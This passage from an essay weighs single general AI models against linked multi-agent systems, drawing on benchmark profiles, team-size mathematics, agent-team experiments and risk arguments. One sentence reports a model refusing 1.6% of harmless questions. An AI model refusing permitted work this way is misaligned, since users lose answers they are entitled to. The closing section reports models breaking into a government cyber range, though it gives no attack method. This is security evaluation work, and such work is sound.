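- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth ten points, so a well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nine points for knowledge. It got only four for visual processing and zero for storing new memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience after training. No healthy adult has a profile like that, and a person who couldn't form new memories would need constant care even if they were very good at mathematics.

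Both models are now old, so their total scores are a poor guide to current systems, but their pattern of strengths and weaknesses is a better guide. Pictures are still the weak point in *Humanity's First Exam*, where they account for 73% of wrong answers, and later tests also show that models have trouble learning from experience.

The definition sets a human standard, but a system that scores 100 need not have a human mix of abilities. It could be far better than any person at mathematics, because skill above that standard doesn't raise the score.

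### Can one number measure intelligence?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to the total. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. Any formula that produces a single score could be replaced by an equally reasonable one that gives a very different answer.

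GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how its ten abilities are weighted. With equal weights, it scores 57%. Someone who thinks a machine doesn't need to form memories, because it can keep notes in a file, could leave that ability out and raise the score to 63%. The score would fall to 32% if that ability got half the total weight, which could suit someone who thinks learning is central to intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combined the same ten results using averages that give extra weight to the weakest abilities, and GPT-5 scored about 24%.

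GPT-5 still ranks at least as high as GPT-4 under all these formulas, whatever the weights, because it scored at least as high on each of the ten abilities. The choice of weights matters much more when comparing a model with a person, because each is better at some things. So the case against a single scale is strongest when the scale is used to measure how close AI is to human level, which is what people most want it for.

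Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier label a photograph completely wrong by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People also misjudge images, as when an optical illusion makes two equal lines look different in length, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

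They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and mistakes is unfamiliar to us, and they call typical human intelligence "familiar". "Strange" doesn't imply worse. The argument applies to impressive results as well. An IQ test is informative about people because those who do well on it tend to have other abilities too. A model can score above average without those abilities, so its score doesn't show that it has them.

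They are right that a single mistake proves very little, but many mistakes are evidence of lower intelligence, even by their own definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, an agent that misreads one image in ten is less intelligent in every environment where it has to read images. How much this lowers its general intelligence depends on how common such environments are, and they are very common in the world people have built.

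### Why the scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others. If intelligence had a vast number of separate dimensions, one might expect that a model's score in mathematics would not help predict its score in reading.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and invented factor analysis to study it. The method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why the scores are correlated. If a single quantity accounts for much of the variation, they call it a general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the method to 591 language models and twelve tests and found strong evidence of such a factor. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related technique on standard benchmarks and found that one component explained about 80% of the variation between models. Within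 a family of similar models, scores on this component rose steadily with the computing used in training.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to give each model a single score. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. With a = 1, a model with a capability of 2 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

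In a 2025 essay, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch described a second, smaller component of benchmark scores that separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are better at vision and mathematics. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be good at working as agents.

A strong common factor is consistent with the evidence of unevenness because factor analysis only compares models with one another. It measures each model's score relative to the average on each test, so a weakness that all models share doesn't show up. In Epoch's formula, that weakness becomes part of D, the test's difficulty. If every model struggles to count objects in pictures, the formula gives the counting test a high difficulty, even though a child could pass it.

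AI models can improve along something close to a single line without ever having a human-like profile of abilities. Similarly, a giraffe's neck, legs and body all get longer together as it ages, but it never has human proportions. Someone who had measured only giraffes would still find a strong general factor of size. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept the common factor as a fact about models that companies have trained by similar methods on similar data, without accepting that all possible intelligences fall on one scale.

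The common factor is also less informative about the best models than about models in general. Across hundreds of models, most of the variation is between weak and strong ones. The few at the top have similar overall scores, so the differences in their profiles matter more. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Fable 5.1. When the index includes only mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

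Their successors differ more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more on Epoch's office tasks. On the picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got 90% on the strict measure and Fable 5.2 got 62%. A company choosing between them would learn very little from their nearly equal overall scores.

### Are the gaps closing?

Some of the gaps are closing quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both after Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions. On the strict measure, the picture score rose from 74% for the first model to 90% for the second. The gap between the best and worst of the benchmark's four broad categories fell from about 19 points to 9. These figures are uncertain, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 12 points for the picture scores, but other developers' models show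 the same trend. Fable 5.1 scored 31% on pictures and Fable 5.2 scored 62%.

Games and office work provide further examples. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues had to remove making a basic chart from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one try. Epoch has partly automated that task.

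Learning from experience looks harder to improve. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. The models available then showed little sign of improvement, and they tried very few of the game's 32 broad types of deck. Consistency is also improving slowly. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that agents' accuracy had risen faster than their ability to get the same result each time.

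The remaining gaps are also changing in character. The business school professor Ethan Mollick calls current models "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, and says that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that this goes slightly too far, since models still make simple errors with pictures. But GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment fits his description well, because someone who glanced at the report on it might have found it convincing.

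Benchmarks may make the gaps look more permanent than they are. Once models pass a test, researchers stop using it and look for one that models still fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had got wrong, and Epoch dropped the chart task when it became too easy. As long as researchers choose tests this way, each new set of results will contain striking failures, even if failures are getting rarer overall.

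Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains. These results don't rule that out. All the tests involve work on a screen and leave out skills such as using one's hands, where the two philosophers think machines are still far behind.

### Is the gap in the model or in how people use it?

A model's score depends partly on how people run it. Users can set most current models to spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues lowered this setting on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's strict score for mathematics and procedures fell from 98% to 55%, while its score for pictures fell only from 70% to 67%. A user who saw only the low setting would underestimate how well the model can follow simple procedures when given more time. But extra reasoning couldn't make up for something the model had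 failed to see, so the weakness with pictures appears to come from the model rather than the setting.

Some failures come from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although all the questions were harmless. Because one refusal can spoil the result for a whole family, these refusals lowered the model's score on the strict measure by more than four points. Its developer could fix this by changing the rules on what the model refuses.

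A model's score also depends on the program around it. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart had less favourable conditions. That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The test may still be a fair measure of what customers get, if the products they use also keep the reasoning.

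Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a model's strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is a model that can't form lasting memories but can read a very long text, so developers paste in everything it might need to remember. This works for a task that takes an afternoon, but over months it becomes slow and expensive, and the model still hasn't learned anything. In their view, this makes models look more general than they are, but a business may not care as long as the work gets done.

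One way to locate a gap in a system's abilities is to supply the missing part and see whether the system then succeeds. Epoch tried this with the board game. Since the agents were bad at working out their own lessons, the researchers gave them a detailed strategy guide, but the agents still struggled. They must also have had trouble applying advice, or playing the game at all. By contrast, a model that miscounts the letters in a sentence can usually get the right answer if it is allowed to write a short program to count them. *Humanity's First Exam* didn't allow this because it was meant to measure the models themselves.

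### What unevenness says about linking

These results support Schneider on one important point. If models keep improving in roughly the way they do now, we have no reason to expect a stage when their strengths and weaknesses match those of humans. They passed most people in mathematics long before they could reliably read a cluttered picture. By the time they lose their last weakness, they will be much further ahead of people in other areas.

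The results don't count against AGI in the looser sense, though, or rule out a single model losing its weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, is better at pictures without being connected to a rival's product.

Linking systems could take advantage of their unevenness. Fable 5.2 is better at office work and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at pictures, so a team of both might do better than either alone, if something sends each job to the right model. On the hardest questions, though, the models in a team would often fail together. In 122 of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*, at least two of the eighteen models made mistakes. In 83 of those families, a single question accounted for at least half the mistakes. Fifteen models from competing companies failed the same question about the position of objects, though they had little trouble with the other three questions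 in its family.

Some of the unreliability can be reduced without a second system. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on their strict measure to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If a model is right five times out of six, and each attempt is independent, asking it five times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 83% to 96%. The other half comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and asking again won't help with those.

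## Whether linking systems adds ability

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms whose members, human or AI, have different skills. The model gives a simple way to tell when a team can do better than any of its members could alone.

### A coder, a writer and a generalist

Suppose a firm makes software and also has to document it. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite, 1 and 9. Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lower of the two numbers:

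competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

This is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 for both the coder and the writer. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has average skills of (5, 5), so its competence is 5, although no member has learned anything. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

A hundred copies of the coder still average (9, 1) and score 1.8. Linking specialists can therefore raise competence only if their skills differ. But a generalist with skills of (6, 6) scores 6 alone, more than the mixed team.

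The coder could also match the team without becoming an all-rounder. If its writing improved from 1 to 3.5, it would score 5.04 alone. Two such systems with opposite strengths, (9, 3.5) and (3.5, 9), would average 6.25 in each skill, so teaming up would raise their competence by only 24%, compared with 178% for the original coder and writer. Teaming up therefore adds less as systems improve at their weakest skills.

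The harmonic mean suits jobs in which good code can't make up for bad documentation. If good code could make up for it, a plain average would be a better measure, and the coder, the writer and the team would all score 5.

Today's best AI models are much less lopsided than the coder and the writer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's office tasks and 62% on the strict picture measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and 90%. If we treat these percentages as rough measures of skill, Fable 5.2 has a competence of 71 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 75. A team with their average skills also gets 75, no better than GPT-6.2 Astra alone. But if a router sends all the office work to Fable 5.2 and all the pictures to GPT-6.2 Astra, the pair has skills of (82, 90) and a competence of 86. With models like these, nearly all the benefit comes from giving each job to the model that does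 it better.

### How large should a team be?

Members of a larger team can divide the work more finely and build on one another's results, but each of them has more colleagues to keep up with. In Imas and colleagues' example, the output per member of a team of m is

competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where c measures how well the members coordinate. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. If c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the team grows. Output per member is highest when the team has

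1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

members. For c = 0.75, the value that the coders and writers have, the best size is 6. For c = 0.9 it is 16.5. If c is 1 or more there is no best size, because a larger team always produces more per member than a smaller one.

Copies are useful in this model too, because they can divide the work. A coder produces 3.6 units alone, while each coder in a team of six produces 5.0. In a team of three coders and three writers, each member produces 13.8. A generalist with skills of (6, 6) and the same c needs no partner for its skills, but it would still produce more with copies of itself, 16.5 units each in a team of six compared with 12.1 alone.

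The formula's best size is the one that gives the most output per agent. Total output keeps growing beyond that size as long as c is above zero, so someone who wants one very valuable result, such as a famous proof, may run far more agents than that.

Imas and colleagues also add a coordinator who scores only 1 at both coding and writing but has a c of 0.97. Adding her to a team of six lowers output per member from 13.8 to 13.0 but raises the team's total from 83 to 91. This suggests that an orchestrator can be worth having even if it is bad at the work it assigns. The model treats coordination as a separate skill, but in practice it often isn't. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, the orchestrator could catch a misread figure only if it understood what the figures meant.

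Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. They regard it as an open empirical question whether AI can reach c = 1, but experiments suggest that current agents are far from it.

### Where teams help and where they get in the way

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine AI models on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In one, members never communicated; in another, an orchestrator directed them; in a third, they debated as equals; and the last combined an orchestrator with direct contact between members. The researchers gave each team about as much total computing as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark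 and working arrangement.

On financial analysis, single agents scored 35% on average and teams with an orchestrator scored 63%, a relative improvement of 81%. A single agent would search the news and then the company's filings without covering enough material, while a team could examine several kinds of source at once. Tomašev and colleagues used the same sort of task to illustrate their patchwork hypothesis.

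By contrast, all four kinds of team did worse than single agents on PlanCraft, which asks agents to make objects in the game Minecraft. Single agents scored 57%, and the teams scored between 17% and 35%, which is 39% to 70% lower. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the diorite on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team with an orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. The agents also used computing to message one another, which left less for the task.

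The effects were mostly smaller on the other four benchmarks. Agents that debated did 9% better than a single agent at finding information on the web, but agents that never communicated did 35% worse. In software engineering, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

Adding agents was unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the published version of the study, Kim and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the combinations on two benchmarks. They recommend it as a practical rule for choosing a system but don't claim it always holds. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, and the newest AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than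 a year old.

If the threshold also holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, and their advantage will move to harder tasks. That would weaken the case for using a team of agents on routine work such as answering a company's email. It matters less for the linked-systems view, which is about tasks that no single system can do yet.

### More agents or more thinking?

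Anthropic's research tool, which runs several copies of Claude at once, is one of the best-known successful teams of AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), it did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test and cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so some of its advantage came from extra computing that Anthropic could have given to a single agent.

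When researchers give a single agent and a team the same amount of computing, the single agent usually does at least as well. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes experiments with four models and five kinds of team on problems that take several steps of reasoning. The single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. *L1* (2025), an earlier test on a small model, found that one long line of reasoning almost always beat a majority vote among shorter attempts.

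According to Imas and colleagues, the philosopher Toby Ord found in 2026 that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Output grew as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team multiplied its output by only 1.4 to 1.6. Using these powers as values of c in the formula for team size gives a best team of between 2.4 and 4.5 members. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar limit on the exam-style questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where debates became more accurate with up to four agents and less accurate with more. The agreement may be a coincidence, since debating an exam question is quite unlike running a firm. Imas and colleagues warn that Ord's figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason for using a team.

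Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar assessment on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* on 17 September 2026. In Imas and colleagues' summary, he attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI to coordination between agents, as opposed to single agents' ability to work on long tasks. The figure is an insider's judgement, and the share would be hard to measure because someone would have to decide what each breakthrough would have looked like without the coordination.

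Brown's estimate is compatible with using very large numbers of agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 10,000 agents were running at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. Running that many agents can help even if they hardly coordinate, because each can try a different approach and only one has to succeed. There was no single-agent run for comparison, so we can't tell from the proof how much the additional agents contributed.

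Giving a single agent and a team the same amount of computing is a fair way to test where an ability comes from, but it can hide a practical limit. A single agent has to keep track of everything it has read, and models get worse at picking out what matters as the text grows. A team can give each member only the part it needs. Extra computing time may therefore help a single agent very little.

### Ten teams of ten

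In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that adding a second agent helped more than doubling one agent's time on a machine-learning task, classifying the points of a network. One agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours used as much computing as one agent working for twelve, and scored 5.4 points higher than one agent did in six.

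The main experiment compared 100 copies of one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, working separately, as one team, and as ten teams of ten. The twelve tasks included writing faster programs for graphics chips, proving theorems and breaking into a web browser. On each task an automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks. They also beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

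A bit of statistics explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of several attempts is on average

mean + a × standard deviation

where a depends only on the number of attempts. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, a single agent had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 81.7. A team of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. That is an advantage of 13%, and the real one was 17%. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from luck in this way.

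The teams also tended to outscore the best of repeated separate attempts. One team of ten agents averaged 79.0 on this task, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and eight of the twelve tasks showed the same pattern. Both groups used ten agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the team's agents shared. They had no roles or manager, only a forum where they could post and read notes.

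When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the teams performed worse. But Kim and colleagues got their best results on financial analysis from teams with an orchestrator. One likely reason is that people can list the parts of a financial analysis in advance, while nobody knows beforehand which idea will make a program faster. An orchestrator that divides up the search for ideas too early may rule out the approach that would have worked.

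Linked teams of weak systems sometimes beat a stronger one. Teams of the small model did better on four of eight tasks than five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, at the same total price. On a long mathematical proof, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team, but eight teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for five GPT-5.6-sol agents that cost the same in total. These results depend on the automatic scorer. Without one, somebody would have to pick the best of ten answers, and for an essay or a business plan that may be as hard as writing a good one.

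*Danus* (2026) describes a similar gain in mathematics, and a clear limit. An earlier version of the system kept the whole proof in one draft, and extra agents interfered with one another. Its developers then split the proof into separate verified facts, so that one agent could work on each. In five days, seven agents established 3,157 facts, of which the final theorem used 664. The rest showed how widely the agents had searched. But when a problem needed an idea that no single call to the model would produce, adding agents led to repeated work and an accumulation of shallow results.

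This limit matters for the prediction that superintelligence will come from linking systems. A team of copies of one model can search more widely and for longer than a single copy, but they may all lack the same idea. A team of different models is more likely to include one that has it.

### Why teams fail

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of language-model agents fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises their evidence, which consists of more than 1,600 records of runs on seven popular systems, with failures sorted into fourteen kinds. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down the failures in about 200 of these records. Roughly 42% came from how people had set up the team, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles, 37% from agents misunderstanding one another or working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of the results.

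Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough, because even a group of very capable people can fail if it is badly organised. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, agrees, and fits almost all the failures in the collection into a standard list of problems that every organisation has to solve. The comparison is also encouraging, because human organisations face all of these problems and still achieve things that no individual could. The largest group of failures consists of design mistakes, which people can fix and a more capable model might be able to work around.

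Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them had to share a job. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on the project, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence, since the agents could write code well enough alone. Two programmers who edit the same program have to tell each other about their changes, because one person's correction can break the other's work.

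Mistakes can also spread from agent to agent. If ten agents work one after another without checks, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job will succeed only about 60% of the time. Checking the work between steps can stop mistakes from spreading.

Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members never communicated amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. But the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

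### Training agents to cooperate

Most of the agents in these experiments learned to work alone, and engineers then told them to cooperate. Anthropic's research tool, for example, relied on long written instructions that fixed each agent's role and the number of agents for each kind of question. In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that developers would instead train agents to decide for themselves how many helpers to start, how to divide a task and what to share. Users of older models similarly had to tell them to "think step by step", until training made the instruction unnecessary. The prediction fits Sutton's bitter lesson, that general methods that use more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

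Epoch also gave reasons why developers would want agents to work together. Agents that edit the same files need to avoid undoing one another's work, and those trying different approaches can save time by telling the others what failed. As tasks get longer, doing everything in sequence becomes too slow. Epoch acknowledged that teams cost more and bring large gains only on tasks that split into parts without much shared context. It believed that most economically valuable tasks split this way, but said the share was an open question.

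Zarov and colleagues tried this kind of training in 2026. Their system, Avalon-M1-Mini, is a language model whose copies are organized like a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, giving each a role such as "Data Engineer". The copies share a message board and can read records of one another's work. After each task, the training rewards every copy for the team's result, without trying to work out what each one contributed.

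Training raised the average score of these teams on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. A trained team with eight hires did better than a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points. It scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for the single copy, but it was no better at programming. Two other models that hadn't had this training did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when they worked in the same kind of team than when they worked alone. So models can learn at least some of the ability to work in a team.

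During training, the agents also changed how they organised themselves. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. At first, most teams planned to give each member a different component of the product. Later, they more often planned separate stages for building, testing and reviewing.

However, most of the team's advantage came from its extra computing. When Zarov and colleagues let a single copy write as much as the whole team, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Eight copies working separately, with a selector choosing among their answers, scored about as well as the team on average. The main benefit of organising the copies into a team was speed. The researchers estimated that the team finished about three times as fast as the single copy and nearly twice as fast as the separate copies.

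These results support Epoch's prediction that developers would train agents to cooperate, but they don't yet show that a cooperating team can do much that its members can't do alone. OpenAI's researchers have also found such training difficult. Imas and colleagues write that the agents easily settle into working independently and never learn to divide the work. If working alone is already nearly as good, the agents get little extra reward for learning to cooperate.

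Better rules may help as well as better training. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system called Economy of Minds, in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, the agents develop specialised roles without anyone assigning them. The researchers used the system for tasks in mathematics, finance and computer hardware design. It is a small version of the markets that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

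### A theoretical argument for agent systems

In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to show mathematically that a system of specialised agents learns far more efficiently than a single model. Their argument uses the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of examples a learner needs grows extremely fast as it has to take more independent quantities into account.

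Suppose all the world's tasks together involve D quantities, but no single task involves more than d. With N training examples, the error of a single model shrinks roughly like N^(−1/D). A router that sends each task to one of K specialists has an error of roughly K × N^(−1/d). If D is 20, d is 5, K is 4 and N is a million, the error is 0.50 for the single model and 0.25 for the specialists. With a billion examples, the errors are 0.35 and 0.06, so the specialists' advantage grows with more data.

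The calculation assumes that tasks separate perfectly and that the router hardly ever makes a mistake. A medical negligence case, for example, needs both law and medicine, so it doesn't belong to either specialist. More importantly, Liao and colleagues assume that the specialists are given the division of the world into tasks and the single model isn't. The single model therefore has to learn about every possible combination of the 20 quantities, including combinations that never occur. Real models learn from real examples, and a large network can learn from them to distinguish poems from tax returns without being given the categories.

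Liao and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the routing system in their proof corresponds to a "mixture of experts", the design of the translation program that Drexler cited. That program was a single model, so the proof supports dividing labour but doesn't favour a network of separate agents over a single model.

Liao and colleagues' second argument, the "average trap", is that a single model must use one set of parameters for every task, so those parameters are a compromise that isn't ideal for any of them. This can happen when a model is too small. But a large enough model may have parameters that work well for all its tasks, and elsewhere in the paper Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training data. The success of foundation models also suggests that training on one subject often helps with others.

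Liao and colleagues recognise that more agents aren't always better. They describe a U-shaped curve in which too few agents means too little specialisation and too many makes routing unreliable. This is plausible and fits the experiments, but their formula doesn't produce it. The term that should fall as the number of agents rises is proportional to that number, so it rises too. To get the U shape, each task would have to become simpler as the number of specialists grew, and the formula doesn't include that.

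They respond to the objection that teams often fail in practice by arguing that most current systems are fixed sequences of steps that engineers designed by hand, and that a better structure would stop errors from spreading. They may be right, but their general theorem applies only to systems that are "well designed" in this sense. It doesn't establish whether anyone will manage to design one, which is what the experiments test.

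### Copies have had most of the tests

The experiments with the most detailed results each linked copies of a single model. Kim and colleagues formed each team from one model, Wang and colleagues ran 100 copies of one model, and every employee in Avalon-M1 runs on the same model as its chief executive. The agents differ only in their instructions and in what they have read or done. This is like building the team in the first example entirely from coders with a skill of (9, 1) and assigning some of them to write.

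The modest results came from teams of copies, so they are weak evidence against Schneider's prediction that systems with different strengths will join together. The patchwork hypothesis also needs agents with complementary skills. A team of copies can't make the kind of gain that took the coder and the writer from 1.8 to 5, because its members all have the same skills.

When ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B beat one, the team made better use of skills the model already had, so the result isn't evidence that linking systems adds new skills. The same would be true of an AGI whose owner ran a million copies. These results best fit the possibility that a general system comes first and large groups of its copies then do much more than it could alone.

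Some evidence suggests that groups do better when their members differ. Imas and colleagues cite Hong and Page, who showed in 2004 that a group of varied problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to have the same blind spots. AI models from different companies vary in their strengths, but they often fail on the same hard questions, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. Systems differ most when they learned from different kinds of data, as a language model and AlphaFold did. Linking such systems clearly adds ability, although the language model usually uses the other system as a tool.

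A proper test of the linked-systems view would give the best single model available ordinary tools and let it work until extra time stopped helping. A team of models from several companies would then attempt the same tasks with the same total computing. A second team of the same size, made up entirely of copies of the best model, would help separate the effect of different skills from the effect of using more models. If the mixed team could do a wide range of things that neither the single model nor its copies could do, the extra ability would have to come from linking different systems.

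## Where the danger arises: one skill, one system or many interacting

Schneider thinks the main danger lies in linked AI systems rather than in any single one. Her claim doesn't depend on whether linking adds ability, because a network can do harm even if it is no more capable than its best member. Other writers see the main danger in a single dangerous skill, which a system could have long before it was good at everything else, or in one very capable agent that pursues the wrong goals.

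### One dangerous skill

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that the debate over AGI distracts people from nearer threats. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, even if it is bad at law or poetry. The same is true of large-scale cyberattacks. The article points out that a toddler with a gun can still kill someone. If AI's abilities stay uneven, the article expects the first risks to whole societies to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, depend on AGI.

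Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes a similar argument in more detail in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. He distinguishes a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, and an asteroid can wipe out most life on Earth without any intelligence. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but through the Soviet security apparatus he had a million people killed in two years, which he couldn't have done in Switzerland.

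Sotos argues that the harm a mind can do depends mostly on what it can control, and that people already control several things that could end civilisation. He therefore worries most about malicious people who use "savant" software, meaning computing systems that greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains. His examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These are much closer to narrow systems than to the chatbots that Schneider calls savants.

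He adds that savant software for biology has to exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence must excel at biology along with everything else. The ability does have to come first, but not necessarily in a separate program. A general model could become superhuman at biology while improving at many other things.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, they act independently, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is then

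median lifetime in years = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifetime would be 231 years, and adding one more biologist would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and one more would shorten it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence would hardly change the total risk if it were no more likely than a biologist to end civilisation.

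The argument's weakness is its assumption that a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year and calculates that it would add as much risk as 50,000 biologists, but he argues that a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more likely than software that wants to kill everyone. Yet by his own formula, adding this machine to a world with 3,000 biologists would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. His argument that superintelligence is unimportant therefore depends much more on his estimate of how many people will soon be able to end civilisation than on the mathematics.

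### Breaking into a company network

Cybersecurity offers better evidence about dangerous skills than biology does, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, without hurting anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the hardest range the institute has built. It imitates a company network with strong security controls, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

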